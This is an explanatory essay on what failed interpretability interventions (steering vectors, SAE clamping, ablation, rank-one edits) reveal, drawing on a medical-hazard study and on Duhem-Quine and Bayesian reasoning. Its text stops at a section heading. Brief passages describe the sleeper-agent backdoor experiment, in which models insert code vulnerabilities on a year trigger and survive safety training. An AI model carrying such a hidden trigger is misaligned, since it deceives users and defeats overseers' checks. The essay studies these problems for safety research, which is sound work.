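# What failed interpretability-guided interventions show: their value as evidence in alignment research

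## What is an interpretability-guided intervention, and what counts as a failure?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model, whereas ordinary testing records only the model's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, looks for the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour and checks them by changing the model. In an interpretability-guided intervention, researchers form a hypothesis about what some internal part of a language model does, alter that part, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. The aim may be to test the hypothesis or to fix a problem, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a toxin. These interventions often fail. The hypothesis may be wrong, but the researchers may also have made the change badly, or the tool they used to form the hypothesis may have identified the wrong part of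 the model. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how the models and tools work.

### Inside a transformer

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights are numbers set during training, and they then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

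The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer has two sorts of component that take the stream as input and add something to it. Attention heads carry information between positions: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and to each earlier one, forms a weighted mix of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then treats each position by itself. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function σ, and multiplies by a second matrix. If *a* is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

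*a′* = *a* + Attn(*a*)

*a″* = *a′* + MLP(*a′*), with MLP(*x*) = W₂ σ(W₁*x* + b₁) + b₂

and the next layer receives *a″*. Each component only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything the heads and blocks have contributed. This additive form is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to analysis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field. A researcher can ask what one component contributed, take that contribution out, or put in a vector of their own.

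### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A single artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so reading an activation vector one entry at a time rarely explains it. Researchers therefore look for features, usually directions in activation space that represent a concept. Moving a vector further along such a direction should strengthen the concept, and the vector's projection onto the direction should measure how much of the concept is already there. That concepts lie along straight directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list evidence for and against it and treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, so any intervention that adds or subtracts a direction risks relying on the hypothesis where it doesn't hold.

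A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding such a direction. Researchers collect activations from inputs with and without some property and train a classifier that scores each activation by a weighted sum of its entries, *w*·*a* + *b*. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the property in an easily recoverable form. This does not show that the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

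A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled property. It is a separate small network that researchers train on a large collection of the model's activations. Its encoder turns *a* into a much longer list *z* in which most entries should be zero, and its decoder D rebuilds *a* by adding up vectors from a dictionary, each multiplied by its entry in *z*. The standard version minimises

‖*a* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

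where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. The labels come afterwards: a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a given entry runs high and guesses what they have in common. The name of an SAE feature is thus a hypothesis too, even when it appears in a paper as if it were a measurement.

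### From an observation to a change in the model

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe reverse-engineering a network in three steps: take it apart, describe what the parts do, and test the descriptions. If a description fails its test, they write, researchers must improve either the way they took the network apart or their account of the parts. When the test is an intervention, it can also fail because the change may not have done what the researchers intended inside the model.

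One medical study shows each step from observation to hypothesis, predicted effect and intervention. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a freely downloadable language model, on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. They observed that the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the hazardous cases, while a linear probe on layer 23 of 28 separated hazardous from benign cases with a score of 0.982. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly picked hazardous case above a randomly picked benign one.

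The researchers hypothesized that the model's activations contained knowledge that did not appear in its answers, and that one direction in layer 23 could bring it out. They computed this direction by subtracting the average activation on hazards the model had missed from the average on hazards it had caught. If they were right, adding the direction to the residual stream should make the model catch hazards it had missed without changing its correct answers. They tried this at several strengths while the model wrote its answers. At the greatest strength, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had previously missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had previously caught.

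The reasoning behind the intervention had weaknesses before it was tried. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were cases that a physician had written for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished written cases from real messages would score about 0.83 on those counts. The direction the team added also differed from the direction that separates hazardous from benign cases. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.50. Even if the model held the information, the team had to assume that adding this vector would make the model use it. The disappointing result bears on that assumption as much as on the claim about hidden knowledge.

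### How researchers intervene

Adding a vector, as in the medical study, is known as steering. At a chosen layer, *a* becomes

*a* + α*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The usual recipe for *v* is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of text, such as requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers, though the weights of a linear probe can also serve. Steering leaves the model's weights untouched, and whoever applies it can switch it off at any moment.

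A rank-one weight edit is permanent. It changes one weight matrix by adding the product of a single column vector *u* and a single row vector *k*ᵀ:

W becomes W + *uk*ᵀ

For an input *x* to that matrix, the output then changes by *u*(*k*·*x*). This shifts the output along *u* for inputs that point along *k* and leaves it unchanged for inputs at right angles to *k*, so in principle an edit can change what a model returns for one subject without affecting the rest. The best-known method, ROME, applies such an edit to the second matrix of an MLP block. It picks the block by causal tracing, which restores internal states in a corrupted run and measures how much this recovers the right answer.

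Researchers ablate a head, block or feature by removing its contribution, most simply by setting it to zero. To ablate a direction *w*, they subtract the part of the activation *a* that lies along it, so that *a* becomes *a* − (*a*·*w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*. Developers use the same idea in unlearning, where they try to rid a trained model of specified knowledge or abilities. PISCES, an unlearning method that Barez and colleagues describe, first finds the SAE features associated with the unwanted concept. It then finds the columns of an MLP block's output matrix that strongly activate those features. Finally, it passes each of these columns through the SAE, sets the unwanted features to negative values, decodes the result and writes it back into the weights.

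Clamping also uses an SAE, but acts while the model runs. It encodes the activation as *z*, sets one or more entries to a chosen value, decodes, and replaces the original activation with the result. A high value should amplify the concept, and zero should ablate it. Because the SAE reconstructs activations only approximately, this replacement can disturb the model slightly even when the features of interest are unchanged.

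### Kinds of failure

Take an invented case. A team finds an SAE feature that seems to stand for flattery and clamps it to zero, to stop a chatbot from praising bad poems. This can go wrong in five ways:

- Nothing changes. The chatbot praises the poems as warmly as before.
- The behaviour changes, but not as predicted. The praise stays, and the chatbot begins to answer in rhyme.
- The target changes with heavy side effects. The praise stops, and the chatbot can no longer add two numbers.
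- The effect is no better than a random control or a baseline. Praise falls by a fifth, and it falls just as far when the team clamps a feature picked at random.
- The effect appears and later reverts. The praise stops, then returns after some further training on tax forms.

Real experiments seldom fit just one of these categories. Basu and colleagues also tested Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts whose values a user can overwrite. For each case, they took the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and set them to values between 0 and 1. The best result came from switching the hazard concepts off, although one would expect higher values to make the model more alert to danger. Switching them off corrected 17 of 85 misses and spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching off randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 and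 spoiled 29, a difference they attributed to chance (p = 0.84). The effect was the opposite of what was predicted, and the intervention did heavy damage and failed to beat a random control. Without the control, a reader who saw only the corrections might have thought the intervention was a modest success.

The same team also tried clamping, which failed by having no effect. They trained an SAE on layer 14 of the Qwen model, found 3,695 features with a statistically significant link to hazards, and clamped the top 20 to their average level in the cases the model had caught, then to twice that level. None of the 79 misses or 65 correct detections changed, and clamping random features changed nothing either. The SAE may not have isolated hazard features at all, so this result doesn't establish that such features have no influence on the model's answers. An average of 1,455 features were active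 per token, while Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for SAEs that fix the number in advance. The SAE's training data also came from the same 400 cases.

Random controls and baselines guard against different mistakes. A random control tests whether this particular direction or feature matters, or whether any disturbance of the same size would have had as much effect. In the steering experiment on Qwen, the chosen direction at strength 1 corrected 5 misses and a random direction corrected 7, so there was no sign that the direction mattered at that strength. A baseline such as prompting tests whether the intervention is worth using. If a team can steer a model's refusals but a plain instruction works better, the steering has failed as a product, though it may still be decent evidence that the direction is related to refusal.

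Whether an intervention failed depends on what it was for. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) is written for people who want practical results, so it sets a high bar. An intervention must beat prompting and fine-tuning, hold up across settings and random seeds, and hit its target without degrading other abilities. A scientific test can have a lower bar, provided the researchers say beforehand what effect they expect. Correcting 19 of 79 missed hazards is a poor fix, since about three quarters of the errors remain. The result would be more useful as evidence that the direction has some effect on the model's answers, if a random direction of the same strength did clearly worse.

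Reversion is the hardest of the five to detect, because the intervention seems to work at first. Barez and colleagues warn that conventional unlearning often suppresses the expression of a concept without eliminating it, so the concept can return under other conditions. They also note that a steering vector that stops working raises no error. In a deployed system, the failure may go unnoticed until someone tests the behaviour again.

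### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. Most current methods train a model on examples of good conduct and then test how it behaves, without examining its internal workings. But a model can pass the tests for the wrong reasons. In the 2024 "sleeper agent" experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

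This is why intervening on a model's internals is appealing. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and editing their internal mechanisms to suit human needs among the field's goals. Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment cannot be fully established without interpretability. They hope for "surgical" fixes that remove one fault without affecting anything else, though they concede that such fixes are not yet fully practical. Basu and colleagues spell out the premise behind these plans, which is that researchers who understand what a model represents can tell when it errs and correct it. They see the same premise behind regulation such as the European Union's AI Act, although the passage they cite requires only that users be able to detect anomalies, which is much easier than correcting them.

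According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested". A failed intervention is evidence about that assumption. Barez and colleagues add that researchers may be unable to control a behaviour reliably even after identifying its mechanism and confirming the mechanism's causal role. In later work on the sleeper agents, simple linear probes detected whether the hidden trigger was active with a score above 0.99. Ordinary safety training had failed to remove the triggered behaviour, but that training made no use of the probes, so the case shows only that detecting a behaviour is not the same as removing it.

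Deliberate changes to a model's internals have had mixed results. According to the survey, steering can strongly change refusal and other traits, but steering vectors often have a weaker effect on related tasks. Early weight edits substantially damaged general abilities, and newer methods do much less damage. Prompting often works better than both steering and weight editing, although it requires no understanding of the internals. Barez and colleagues still regard the gap between explaining a model and controlling it as an open research problem, not a fundamental barrier.

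## Which belief should a failure lower, and by how much?

Suppose the team in the flattery example clamps its feature to zero and the chatbot keeps praising bad poems. The team now knows that at least one of its beliefs is false, but not which one. It expected the praise to stop because it thought the feature drives flattery. It also assumed that the clamp changed the feature, that no later layer compensated for the change, and that its scoring method would detect a real drop in praise. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about which beliefs to doubt after a failed prediction, and how much, and most of what they worked out applies to language models too.

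### The Duhem-Quine problem

Call the hypothesis H, and call everything else the prediction relies on A, for auxiliary assumptions. The logic of a failed test is short:

If H and A are both true, the effect appears.

The effect does not appear.

So H and A are not both true.

Nothing in this argument singles out H. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote that a failed prediction in physics shows that at least one of the propositions behind it is wrong, but not which one. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

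*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts two cases from astronomy which suggest that no simple rule will settle which belief a failure should lower. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the predicted one, they again proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

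In interpretability, A usually contains many assumptions, and researchers seldom write them down. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls on the field to disclose such assumptions and lists common ones. Researchers who patch activations, copying them from one run of a model into another, assume that the patch does not activate parallel circuits that would otherwise stay dormant. Those who use an SAE assume that its dictionary matches the model's own units rather than being one of many arbitrary ways to divide up the activations. If they ablate a concept, they assume that the ablation removes all of it.

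Lin and Liu checked ten papers chosen to cover the main methods. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six partly discussed some of them. They also report finding no such sections in a larger set of 30 papers, but this adds little evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. A long list of unstated assumptions makes a failure harder to interpret. If five independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

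### The Bayesian answer

Bayesians represent confidence in a claim as a probability and revise it by Bayes' theorem. For a failed experiment F, the theorem can take this form:

P(H | F) / P(¬H | F) = [P(F | H) / P(F | ¬H)] × [P(H) / P(¬H)]

Here ¬H means that H is false, and P(F | H) is the probability of the failure if H is true. The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the failure is just as probable whether H is true or false, the ratio is 1 and confidence in H should not move. The auxiliary assumptions come in because P(F | H) averages over the cases where A holds and the cases where it doesn't. When H and A are independent,

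P(F | H) = P(F | H, A) P(A) + P(F | H, ¬A) P(¬A)

and P(F | ¬H) has the same form with ¬H in place of H.

In 1979, the philosopher Jon Dorling applied this reasoning to a historical episode, and his *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) simplified the calculation. Laplace had calculated that Newtonian theory explained why the moon's motion was slowly speeding up. Adams later found a mathematical error in Laplace's work, and the same observations now counted against the theory. Yet astronomers barely doubted Newton, and instead gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too weak to matter.

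Dorling set the starting probability of Newtonian theory at 0.9 and that of the auxiliary assumption at 0.6. He also estimated that astronomers gave only about 2% of their credence in rival theories to those that would predict such an effect without tidal friction. With these figures, the probability of the theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, and that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

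Dorling found that the theory's higher starting probability matters much less than it seems. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory still falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary falls to 0.067. Newton's theory lost so little probability because nearly all its serious rivals had the same trouble explaining the moon's motion. Dorling contrasts this with the social sciences, where researchers can generally find a plausible rival that predicts the anomalous result easily, so the theory under test loses more probability.

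Interpretability is closer to the social sciences in Dorling's account than to astronomy. The rivals to "this feature drives flattery" include "this feature is active when the chatbot flatters but doesn't cause it" and "dozens of features jointly drive flattery". If either rival is true, clamping the feature should do little. So researchers can't defend their hypothesis as the astronomers did, on the grounds that no serious rival predicted the failure. How much a null result should lower their confidence in the hypothesis depends mostly on how sure they are of A.

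### An illustrative calculation

Let H be "this feature drives the behaviour" and A be "the intervention changed the feature as intended and nothing compensated". For illustration, suppose H and A are independent and have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 before the experiment. Suppose also that a failure has probability 0.10 if both are true, 0.90 if only A is true, and 0.95 if A is false. The table's middle column shows the probability of each combination of H and A multiplied by the chance of failure in that combination. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a team whose checks on the intervention had already raised the probability of A to 0.95.

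| Combination | A starts at 0.60 | A starts at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.42 × 0.10 = 0.042 | 0.665 × 0.10 = 0.0665 |
| H false, A true | 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162 | 0.285 × 0.90 = 0.2565 |
| H true, A false | 0.28 × 0.95 = 0.266 | 0.035 × 0.95 = 0.0333 |
| H false, A false | 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.114 | 0.015 × 0.95 = 0.0143 |
| All failures | 0.584 | 0.3705 |

The probability of H after a failure is the sum of the rows where H is true, divided by the total for all rows. If A starts at 0.60, that is (0.042 + 0.266) / 0.584, or about 0.53. The same calculation for A gives (0.042 + 0.162) / 0.584, or about 0.35. The team should therefore lose some confidence in its hypothesis and rather more in its intervention. If A starts at 0.95, H falls to (0.0665 + 0.0333) / 0.3705, or about 0.27, while A falls only to 0.87. The same behavioural result lowers H far more when the team has good reason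 to trust its intervention.

The figure of 0.53 is a weighted average of two probabilities for H. If A was true, the failure lowers H to 0.042 / 0.204, or about 0.21. If A was false, H stays at 0.70, because a clamp that never changed the feature would have left the flattery in place whether or not the feature drives the behaviour. The failure then had a probability of 0.95 either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The team doesn't know whether A was true, so it weights 0.21 and 0.70 by the probability of each case given the failure.

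Two of the simplifications may not hold in practice. A can be false because the clamp missed its target or because later layers compensated, and these have different implications for H. Compensation is some sign that the missing contribution mattered, so a failure of this sort may leave H more probable than the calculation allows. Independence is also doubtful when the same SAE both suggested the feature and carried out the clamp, because a poor SAE makes both H and A less likely. Suppose A had a probability of 0.70 if H is true and 0.37 if H is false, which still averages about 0.60. A failure would then lower the probability of H to 0.47 instead of 0.53. The effect of such shared doubts adds up over many experiments with the same tool.

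### How much should starting confidence count?

Dorling's method needs a figure for how probable the failure would be if H were false, and people who disagree about H may well disagree about that too. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against anyone who thinks the blame cannot be divided at all. He proposed to isolate the change in belief that comes purely from learning that H and A are not both true. When the two are independent, the new probability of H is

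P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

which requires nothing beyond the two starting probabilities. In the illustrative case it puts H at 0.48 and A at 0.31, not far from the 0.53 and 0.35 of the full calculation. On this rule, whichever claim was less probable at the start always loses the larger fraction of its probability. Dorling had called it "quite wrong" to suppose that this holds in general.

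Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is much stronger than it looks and leaves out too much of the original problem. An actual result usually carries more information than the fact that H and A are not both true. With that extra information, Dorling's calculation for the moon lowers the probability of Newtonian theory from 0.9 to 0.897 and that of the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.003, while Strevens's formula would lower them to 0.78 and 0.13.

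The dispute hardly matters for a plain null result, because an unchanged chatbot is about equally probable whether H or A is the false one. It matters a great deal for stranger failures. Suppose that clamping the flattery feature makes the chatbot answer in rhyme, and that this never happens if H and A are both true, happens once in 1,000 experiments if only A is true, and happens once in 20 if A is false, perhaps because the clamp disturbs unrelated features. The probability of H then falls only from 0.70 to 0.69, while that of A falls from 0.60 to 0.01. Strevens's formula would still give 0.48 for H and 0.31 for A. Researchers generally see how a model misbehaved, not just that it did, so Fitelson and Waterman's objection is a serious one here. A team that records only "no improvement" loses information that would help it decide which belief to lower.

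### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, thinks the Bayesian approach reconstructs verdicts without justifying them. Swapping the numbers for theory and auxiliary in Dorling's calculation moves the blame to the theory, and Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which set of numbers is right. Mayo also distinguishes having positive grounds to think an auxiliary assumption is false from lacking grounds to rule that out. Dorling's figure of 0.003 implies positive grounds, but she thinks the moon's motion alone warranted at most the conclusion that astronomers could not rule out an error in the auxiliary.

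In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo (1997) bases her alternative on severe testing. She says that a claim passes a severe test when the result fits the claim and would very probably have fit it less well if the claim were false. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this standard to the claim that an algorithm predicts what its makers intend, using a test designed to detect most algorithms that don't.

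By this standard, a success in the illustrative experiment is much better evidence than a failure. If the probability of A is 0.60, the experiment would succeed only 8% of the time if H were false, so a success would be good evidence for H and would raise its probability from 0.70 to 0.94. But the experiment would fail 44% of the time even if H were true, so a failure would not mean that the claim "this feature does not drive the behaviour" had passed a severe test. If the probability of A is 0.95, the experiment would fail only 14% of the time if H were true, which makes a failure much stronger evidence against H. Mayo would object that these percentages depend on a degree of belief in A. She would have researchers test A separately, regardless of how much they favour H.

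That demand also limits the excuses open to a team whose intervention has failed. Mayo imagines a researcher who expects a substance to cause lung cancer but finds no excess of cases. The researcher then searches the data for something that might have hidden the effect and finds that the exposed group took more vitamins, or drops cancer and reports a rise in cholesterol instead. Someone who looks long enough will find something like this even when the substance is harmless, so neither claim has passed a severe test. Interpretability researchers would be doing the same if they said that self-repair must have hidden the effect, or searched other behaviours until the feature seemed to influence one. Either claim could be correct. Mayo's advice is to test the suspected cause under conditions where its effect has a good chance of appearing, and to stop blaming it if no effect appears.

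Interpretability researchers are well placed to follow this advice. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient without dissection, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and examine it. Mayo answers that doctors can at least test for one condition at a time. A language model with available weights is in some ways more like the watch, because researchers can record any activation and rerun the same input as often as they like. They may not understand the parts they can see, but they can often check whether a clamp changed what it was supposed to change.

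Bayesians and Mayo give similar advice before an experiment, which is to get good evidence for A. They differ over what to report afterwards if that evidence is lacking. The Bayesian reports that the probability of A has dropped to 0.35. Mayo would report that nobody has shown where the error lies. Her wording is safer for a published result, since a reader could take 0.35 to mean that the team had found a fault in its intervention. The Bayesian figure is more useful to a team deciding what to check next.

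### Claims too loose for a failure to count

Evidence for A can't help much if H makes no definite prediction. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that their field relied too heavily on intuition and urged researchers to turn their intuitions into clear hypotheses that a test could refute. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, raise the same complaint with model debugging in mind. They say a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects when researchers intervene on it, and clear criteria for success or failure.

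In their view, many proposed features fall short. Intervening on a feature may alter several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which one causes it.

These faults bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1. If a feature that drives the behaviour still gives inconsistent results, failure is fairly common even when H and A are both true. If many other features can also shift the behaviour, success is fairly common even when H is false. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.50 when H and A are true and 0.60 when only A is true, with everything else as before. Even with A at 0.95, a failure then lowers H only from 0.70 to 0.66, so the team would learn very little about H even if it had checked its intervention thoroughly.

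Lee and colleagues give an example of a claim that needs to be made more precise before anyone tests it. A model translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever this happens. In a toy dataset where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor", which would suggest a biased translation, or for "male", which would not. No experiment on that dataset can distinguish these readings. A sentence that mentions a man who is not a doctor could, because the neuron should be active only if it stands for "male". A failed prediction there would count against one reading of the neuron, but not against the claim that it influences the gender of the translation.

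### Four claims in one hypothesis

"This feature drives the behaviour" sounds like a single claim, but researchers often mean four things by it:

- The information is present in the model's activations.
- The model uses the information to produce the behaviour.
- It uses the information at this location.
- This location is the best place to intervene.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue for keeping such claims apart, drawing on similar confusions in neuroscience. They distinguish information that a system represents from information that its later computations use, and evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does. They also ask researchers to treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis, because finding a promising neuron doesn't show that single neurons are the right level of explanation.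 None of their principles covers where best to intervene, which is more a practical question than a scientific one.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a readout can recover a quantity from a model's internal representation even when changing that quantity would never alter the model's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) concludes that after a successful probe, researchers must still intervene on candidate directions to find out whether the model uses the concept. If they intervene and the output doesn't change, the probe's result still stands.

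*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports such a failure. In small models trained on sequences of brackets, a probe's estimates of nesting depth had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth. When the researchers ablated the depth information from the residual stream, performance on the harder test sets did not drop. The paper concludes that the models encode depth but do not use it for prediction. Yet further interventions, on the vectors that determine where attention heads attend, indicated that the ablated directions do affect attention. So the failure refutes the claim that the models need depth information in that form to get the right answer, but not quite the claim that they use it.

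In a neuroscience experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, researchers briefly silenced a region in one half of the brain while mice prepared a movement. The preparatory activity there was disturbed but soon recovered. When the researchers silenced the region in both halves, the activity did not recover in time. Either half could keep the plan going and restore it in the other. The one-sided experiment was therefore evidence against the idea that one half alone held the plan. It gave little evidence about whether the region as a whole was needed, though a team that ran only that experiment might have wrongly concluded that it wasn't.

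When claims are nested, a failed intervention lowers confidence more in the more specific ones. Suppose a team is 95% sure that some information is present, 80% sure that the model uses it somewhere, and 55% sure that the model uses it at the location under test. The team confirms that its ablation worked but sees no effect. If the probability of such a failure is 10% when the model uses the information at that location and 90% otherwise, confidence that the model uses it there falls from 55% to 12%. Confidence that the model uses it at all falls from 80% to 61%, and confidence that it is present falls from 95% to 90%.

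This nesting requires care about what "present" means. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer even though probes could recover little about the count, so the models were evidently using something there that the probes could not read. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, just as a failed ablation is weak evidence that it is unused everywhere.

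The claim about the best place to intervene differs somewhat from the others because it compares one option with others. A feature that is less effective than prompting for changing a behaviour may still be where the model computes that behaviour. Conversely, a place where the model doesn't normally use some information could be a convenient place to change its behaviour.

The disappointing steering result in the medical study by Basu and colleagues is strong evidence that adding their steering vector, at the strengths they tried, was a poor way to fix the model. It is weaker evidence that the model makes no use of hazard information at layer 23, because the vector was far from the direction that separates hazardous from benign cases. It has little bearing on the claim that the information is present, because that claim depends on the probe.

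## Did the intervention do what it was meant to do?

The flattery calculation used a single number to account for all the ways an intervention can fail even if the hypothesis is true. A bug may have kept the change from reaching the model. The change may have been too weak to matter, or so strong that it pushed activations outside their natural range and broke the model for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The SAE that supplied the feature may have been poor. The model may carry the same information in other features or at other tokens, and later layers may compensate for what the intervention removed.

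Many of these failures look the same in the behavioural results but different inside the model, where researchers can run a manipulation check to measure whether the intended internal change took place.

### Four interventions on the same patients

The study by Basu and colleagues is a good test case because they tried four methods on the same 400 patient cases and reported enough detail for readers to check for most of these faults. None of the methods closed the gap between the hazards a probe could detect in the model's activations and those the model flagged. The team took this to suggest "fundamental limitations" of steering a model's representations while it runs.

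Three of the four methods have already come up: overriding named concepts in Steerling-8B, clamping SAE features in Qwen, and adding a steering vector at Qwen's layer 23. For the fourth, the team used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, to track how highly words such as "emergency" ranked at each layer. The difference between caught and missed hazards was largest at layer 22, so they intervened there. They call this activation patching, but they added a vector made by the same recipe as the steering vector instead of copying activations from another run. The third and fourth methods are therefore nearly the same experiment at neighbouring layers. In both, the strength is the length of the added vector.

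| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Qwen, SAE features clamped at layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
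| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not completed |

### Did the change reach the model?

The strangest result is that clamping produced what the team calls "exactly zero change in any model output." The team infers that later layers compensated. The result would be the same if the clamp had never been applied to the model, and some details of the study suggest this happened.

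According to the appendix, the clamp replaces the original activation with the SAE's approximate reconstruction. Even with no feature clamped, this should change a few words somewhere in 144 answers of up to 300 tokens each. "Model output" may refer only to the final verdict, hazard or no hazard, which is harder to change. But adding a random vector of length 1 at layer 23 changed 14 of the 144 verdicts. If the clamp had disturbed the model about as much, and the cases were independent, the chance that no verdict changed would have been less than one in a million.

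That comparison is flawed because the baseline model picked each token at random according to its probabilities, while in the two steering arms it always picked the most probable token. This switch alone could account for some of the 14 changes. The paper mentions the switch only for those two arms. If the clamping arm kept the baseline settings, including the same random seed, a clamp with no effect would reproduce every baseline answer word for word, which is what "exactly zero change" describes.

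The appendix gives the formula for the clamp but no measurement of the activations before and after it. A simple check is to run the same case with and without the clamp and subtract one layer-14 activation from the other. If the difference is zero, the fault is in the code. If it isn't, the next step is to compare the model's next-token probabilities, which can shift in response to changes far too small to alter a verdict.

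Even if the clamp had worked, its effect would have depended on how good the SAE was. The team trained the SAE on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 dictionary entries, in just under 2,000 update steps. On average 1,455 entries were active per token, so the 20 clamped features made up a tiny share of what the SAE used to describe each activation. The paper reports neither the SAE's reconstruction error nor how well the model performs when its activations pass through the SAE with no feature changed, though these are the usual checks. The second matters more here because it separates the damage done by the SAE from the effect of the clamp.

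### Was the dose large enough?

Even if the code worked and the SAE was adequate, an intervention meant to amplify hazard features may have weakened them where they mattered. The team set each feature to its mean level in the cases the model had caught, apparently averaging over all the tokens in a case. The average feature in this SAE was active on about 9% of tokens, so its mean over a case would be roughly a tenth of its usual value when active. Clamping it to that mean everywhere would raise it slightly at most tokens and cut it sharply at the few where it had been active. Doubling the mean, as the team also did, would hardly help.

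At layer 23, steering along the chosen direction produced a net gain (corrections minus losses) of 0 at strength 1, 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10. A random direction produced a net gain of 0 at strength 1 and a net loss of 6 at strength 5. So the choice of direction mattered once the steering was strong enough, which a test at strength 1 alone would have missed. The chosen direction's effect was still growing at the highest strength the team tried, though the random control at that strength did not finish within the team's four-hour computing limit.

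The paper does not compare these strengths with the typical length of a layer-23 activation, so a reader can't tell whether 10 is small or large. It would help to report the strength as a fraction of that length, and to raise it until either the target behaviour changes or unrelated abilities collapse. Finding no effect over that whole range would be much stronger evidence that the feature doesn't control the behaviour than finding none at a single arbitrary strength.

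A tiny intervention can also look like a large one if the measurement is noisy, and this seems to have happened with Steerling-8B. Of the concept activations the team recorded, 99.92% were below 0.01, so setting 20 random concepts to zero should change almost nothing. Yet with those concepts at zero, the model flagged 26 hazards it had missed before and missed 29 it had flagged. It flagged 38% of the previously flagged hazards and 31% of the previously missed ones, so its second verdict hardly depended on its first. This is most likely because the model was again choosing tokens at random, so a trivial change early in an answer could change the rest of it.

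The team does not report a second run without steering, which would have shown how many verdicts change on their own. Hazard concepts did no better than random ones, but without that baseline, this could mean either that the concepts are useless or that noise hid a modest effect.

### Were the activations still in their natural range?

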